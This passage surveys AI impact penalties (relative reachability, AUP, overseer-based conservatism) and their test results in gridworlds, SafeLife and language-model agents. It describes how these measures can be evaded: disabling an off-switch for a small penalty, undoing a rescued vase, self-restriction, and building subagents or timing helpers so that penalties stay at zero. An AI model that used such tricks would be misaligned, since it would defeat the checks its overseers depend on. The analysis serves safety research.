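The first tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines with several measures in the sushi restaurant and two other worlds, averaging over 20 runs. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken without them, so keeping it intact counted as impact at every later step. The stepwise baseline never caused this, because it penalizes each action only once.

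In the other world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved again. Agents with relative reachability or AUP took the longer route, which leaves the box movable. Penalties based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline failed with every baseline, because even the push on the longer route is irreversible and gets the full penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight on each penalty using a performance score hidden from the agents. The results show how well a measure can work with a good weight, so a designer who didn't know the side effects in advance might do worse.

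Turner and colleagues tested five hazards: a crate that can get stuck in a corner, a person in the way, an off-switch, the vase on the belt, and a pallet that the agent should allow to reach a person. Most AUP agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The planning agents had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
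|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, without looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
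| AUP, starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The failures depend mostly on the baseline and on whether gains are penalised, rather than on the choice between reachability and auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains. It is more surprising that random goals worked at all. In the crate world, five random goals were enough, probably because getting the crate stuck makes many goals harder.

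### SafeLife

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark and argued that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could handle such large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks.

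The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells, but was not told to leave the green cells alone. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. A neural network learned from 100,000 steps of random play to compress each observation into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue that reward, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

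| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with yellow cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state protected the green cells as well as AUP or better in some of the first three tasks, where little moved by itself. In the last task, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's weight still had to be set carefully, because the agent became more cautious at five times the default and stopped moving at higher settings. Results also varied between randomly generated sets of levels, and the main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on.

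### Language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses almost the same formula for agents built on language models, but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models, hand-written checks or anything else that scores actions. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a designated baseline action, such as deferring or doing nothing. The overseers can use different standards for what is good. The formula doesn't include the agent's confidence, since each overseer scores two specified actions.

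The method also adjusts the weight on the penalty after each action:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target)

Suppose the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the target is one violation in 20 actions, and the step size is 1. A violation then raises the weight by 0.95 and a safe action lowers it by 0.05, so the weight holds steady when violations occur at the target rate. In tests on software tasks and text games, violation rates closely matched the targets, and weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. But the guarantee is about long-run rates, so the weight would rise too late to prevent a catastrophe that can happen only once. The guarantee also requires someone to notice each violation.

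Other recent work on side effects doesn't use a null action. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals, whereas SafeLife measures only whether an agent does damage. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains small models to ask for confirmation before using risky tools, and recommends noting each tool's effects in its description. Models that never saw such notes tied the habit of asking to particular tool names and lost much of it with unfamiliar tools.

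### Abilities the agent already has

AUP measures changes in what an agent could do, so it can penalize using an ability much less than acquiring it. Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam, and one auxiliary goal gives a single reward of 1 when the valley floods. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Opening the gates now is worth 1 for that goal, and waiting a step before opening them is worth 0.9, so opening them now adds only 0.1 to the penalty. With the discount of 0.996 used in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, it would add 0.004. Now suppose the agent doesn't control the gates, and an engineer makes a one-time offer of the controls. Accepting would make a flood possible at the next step, which is worth 0.9 instead of 0, so accepting adds 0.9 to the penalty.

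The penalty for the flood isn't necessarily small, because other auxiliary goals may depend on a dry valley. If one of them gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the valley is dry, doing nothing is worth 10 and opening the gates is worth 0, so that goal adds 10 to the penalty. Relative reachability would also penalize the flood, since every state with a dry valley becomes unreachable. AUP misses harm only when it leaves the agent about as able as before to pursue every auxiliary goal.

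Turner gives an example of such harm in the discussion of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A vase breaking on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's attainable utilities. He says his main purpose is to stop AIs from seeking catastrophic amounts of power, and that penalising all the side effects people mind would need more information about what they value. Limiting the penalty to that purpose is reasonable if the agent starts with little power, but less reassuring if it already runs the dam.

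This fault resembles the confidence loophole because the baseline already contains the effect in both cases. But here the baseline contains what the agent could do, whether or not the agent expects to do it. The goal that rewards flooding adds 0.1 at both p = 0.001 and p = 0.999.

### Delayed effects

The plain stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. In Vika's example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still intact, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The off-switch test had a similar problem. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so it could do nothing for one step and still have time. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling the switch at the first opportunity incurs a penalty of only 1 for an auxiliary goal of staying on. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would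 be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount, or 250 at γ = 0.996.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout. The designer forecasts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for some time, and compares this with a forecast in which the agent does nothing throughout. The vase breaks only in the first forecast. A nine-step rollout would miss the explosion of a bomb with a ten-step fuse, so Krakovna and colleagues compare the two forecasts at every later step, giving less weight to more distant steps.

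Rollouts penalise the agent for setting a harm in motion, but they don't give it a reason to stop the harm afterwards. Vika describes a car that accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose hitting the pedestrian counts as an impact of 5. The agent incurs this penalty when it accelerates, because in the rollout the car carries on and hits the pedestrian. Once the car is moving, doing nothing adds no further penalty. Braking changes the outcome, so it adds another 5 if the measure penalises all changes. The agent's total penalty is then 5 if it hits the pedestrian and 10 if it brakes.

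A confident agent with the marginal baseline is also penalized more for preventing a catastrophe than for causing it. Here, however, that happens because of the car's speed, which moved the baseline. The agent's beliefs about braking didn't affect the baseline, so an agent that fully expected to brake would get the same penalties.

Vika suggests going back to the inaction baseline, under which the car never set off and the pedestrian is alive. This gives the agent a reason to brake, but it also brings back the incentive for an agent that rescues a vase to break it afterwards. A designer could prevent that by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is intact, or by restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Both fixes depend on the designer describing the task well.

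### Giving up future options

An agent can also reduce its penalty by restricting itself. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its one auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps, starting and ending seven squares from the red button and passing within three squares of it. The long route takes 46 steps and goes up to 30 squares away from the red button.

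Each step incurs a penalty for the change in how soon the robot could reach the red button. With a discount of 0.8, for instance, the penalties are:

- short route: 2 × (0.8³ − 0.8⁷), or about 0.60
- long route: 2 × (0.8⁷ − 0.8³⁰), or about 0.42
- making the red button permanently unreachable, then taking the short route: 0.8⁷, or about 0.21

The robot therefore prefers to disable itself first, even though it never intended to press the red button. It gives up a move that matters only in the imagined worlds that the penalty compares. This makes it time-inconsistent. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* points out that a designer could make the robot formally consistent by treating "unable to turn south" as a fact about the world instead of a restriction on the robot, but the robot would still disable itself.

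One defender replies that this is sometimes welcome. An agent that has to gain some ability to do its job might go to extra trouble to gain it in a narrow, specialised form instead of becoming more powerful in general. That defence works when the restriction really limits the agent, but not when it applies only in circumstances that will never arise.

A robot that is 99.9% sure it will never go near the red button gets no reduction in its penalty for being sure, so this isn't the confidence loophole.

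### Subagents

An agent can also escape these penalties by building another agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot has an AUP penalty with the stepwise baseline and one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. It builds a second robot without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. At every stage, the first robot could still have reached the red button just as fast, so it incurs no penalty. It then takes the null action forever. This matches the baseline, so its penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

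Rollouts help somewhat. If the first robot does nothing both in the rollout and in reality, the second robot can't tell the imagined situation from the real one, so it can't behave well only in the imagined one. With the inaction baseline, a penalty for losing power still works, because the first robot has to keep enough control to make up for anything it gives away, but a penalty for gaining power fails if the first robot gives up control of the second. The measure can't simply include the second robot's abilities, since somebody would have to define what counts as a subagent. The post compares a robot whose program takes it straight past the red button with a boulder whose momentum carries it past, since neither can turn aside.

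A designer could use the agent's real goal as the auxiliary goal. A powerful helper then counts as impact, because it makes the agent better at achieving that goal. But the agent could hide this too, by programming the helper to waste one turn if it is finished on schedule and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. Pausing construction for a turn then doesn't change when the helper starts, so continuing at any step looks the same as doing nothing.

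This weakness comes from measuring the agent's abilities instead of the state of the world. It doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to build the subagent, so it isn't the confidence loophole. Suppose the subagent will take the risky action once it is running. If the agent attaches the legs and then does nothing, the chance of catastrophe is 0.95, and if it does nothing at all, the chance is 0.01. A penalty on listed variables with inaction rollouts would therefore register 0.94 for attaching the legs. But it would catch only changes in those variables, which is the limitation AUP was meant to avoid.

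### When doing nothing is dangerous

A null action is a sensible baseline only if doing nothing is safe. Naiff and Goel discuss a self-driving car about to enter a curve, where doing nothing means crashing. Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.95 if the car does nothing, 0.95 if it deliberately drives off the road, and 0.01 if it steers through the curve. Driving off the road then has a gap of zero, while steering has a gap of 0.94. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would also incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

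A fully confident agent would have these same gaps with the marginal baseline, but here they come from the designer's choice of null action and are the same at every p. A commenter on Vika's post asks whether the baseline should distinguish good defaults from bad ones. Vika answers that the baseline is meant to describe what happens without the agent, not what should happen, so that the agent isn't blamed for other people's actions. That answer suits a restaurant robot better than a driver. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that some environments have no null action.

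The alternatives replace "do nothing" with another modest behaviour. For the car, this could be following the road, though Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. Overman and Bayati allow the baseline to be the action that scores lowest on a known measure of harm, or the one on which the overseers' scores vary least. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand control to a human at any step. Its reference point is how well things would go if the agent always did so. Kosoy's proposal concerns performance instead of side effects, but a designer could use the same default for an impact penalty, as long as the human is available and can take over in time.

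Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, one that can stay on the road but can't do anything ambitious. The penalty would then measure how far the agent departs from ordinary competent behaviour. The designer would have to train this policy separately and keep it fixed, because a policy trained on the agent's own driving would bring back the loophole.
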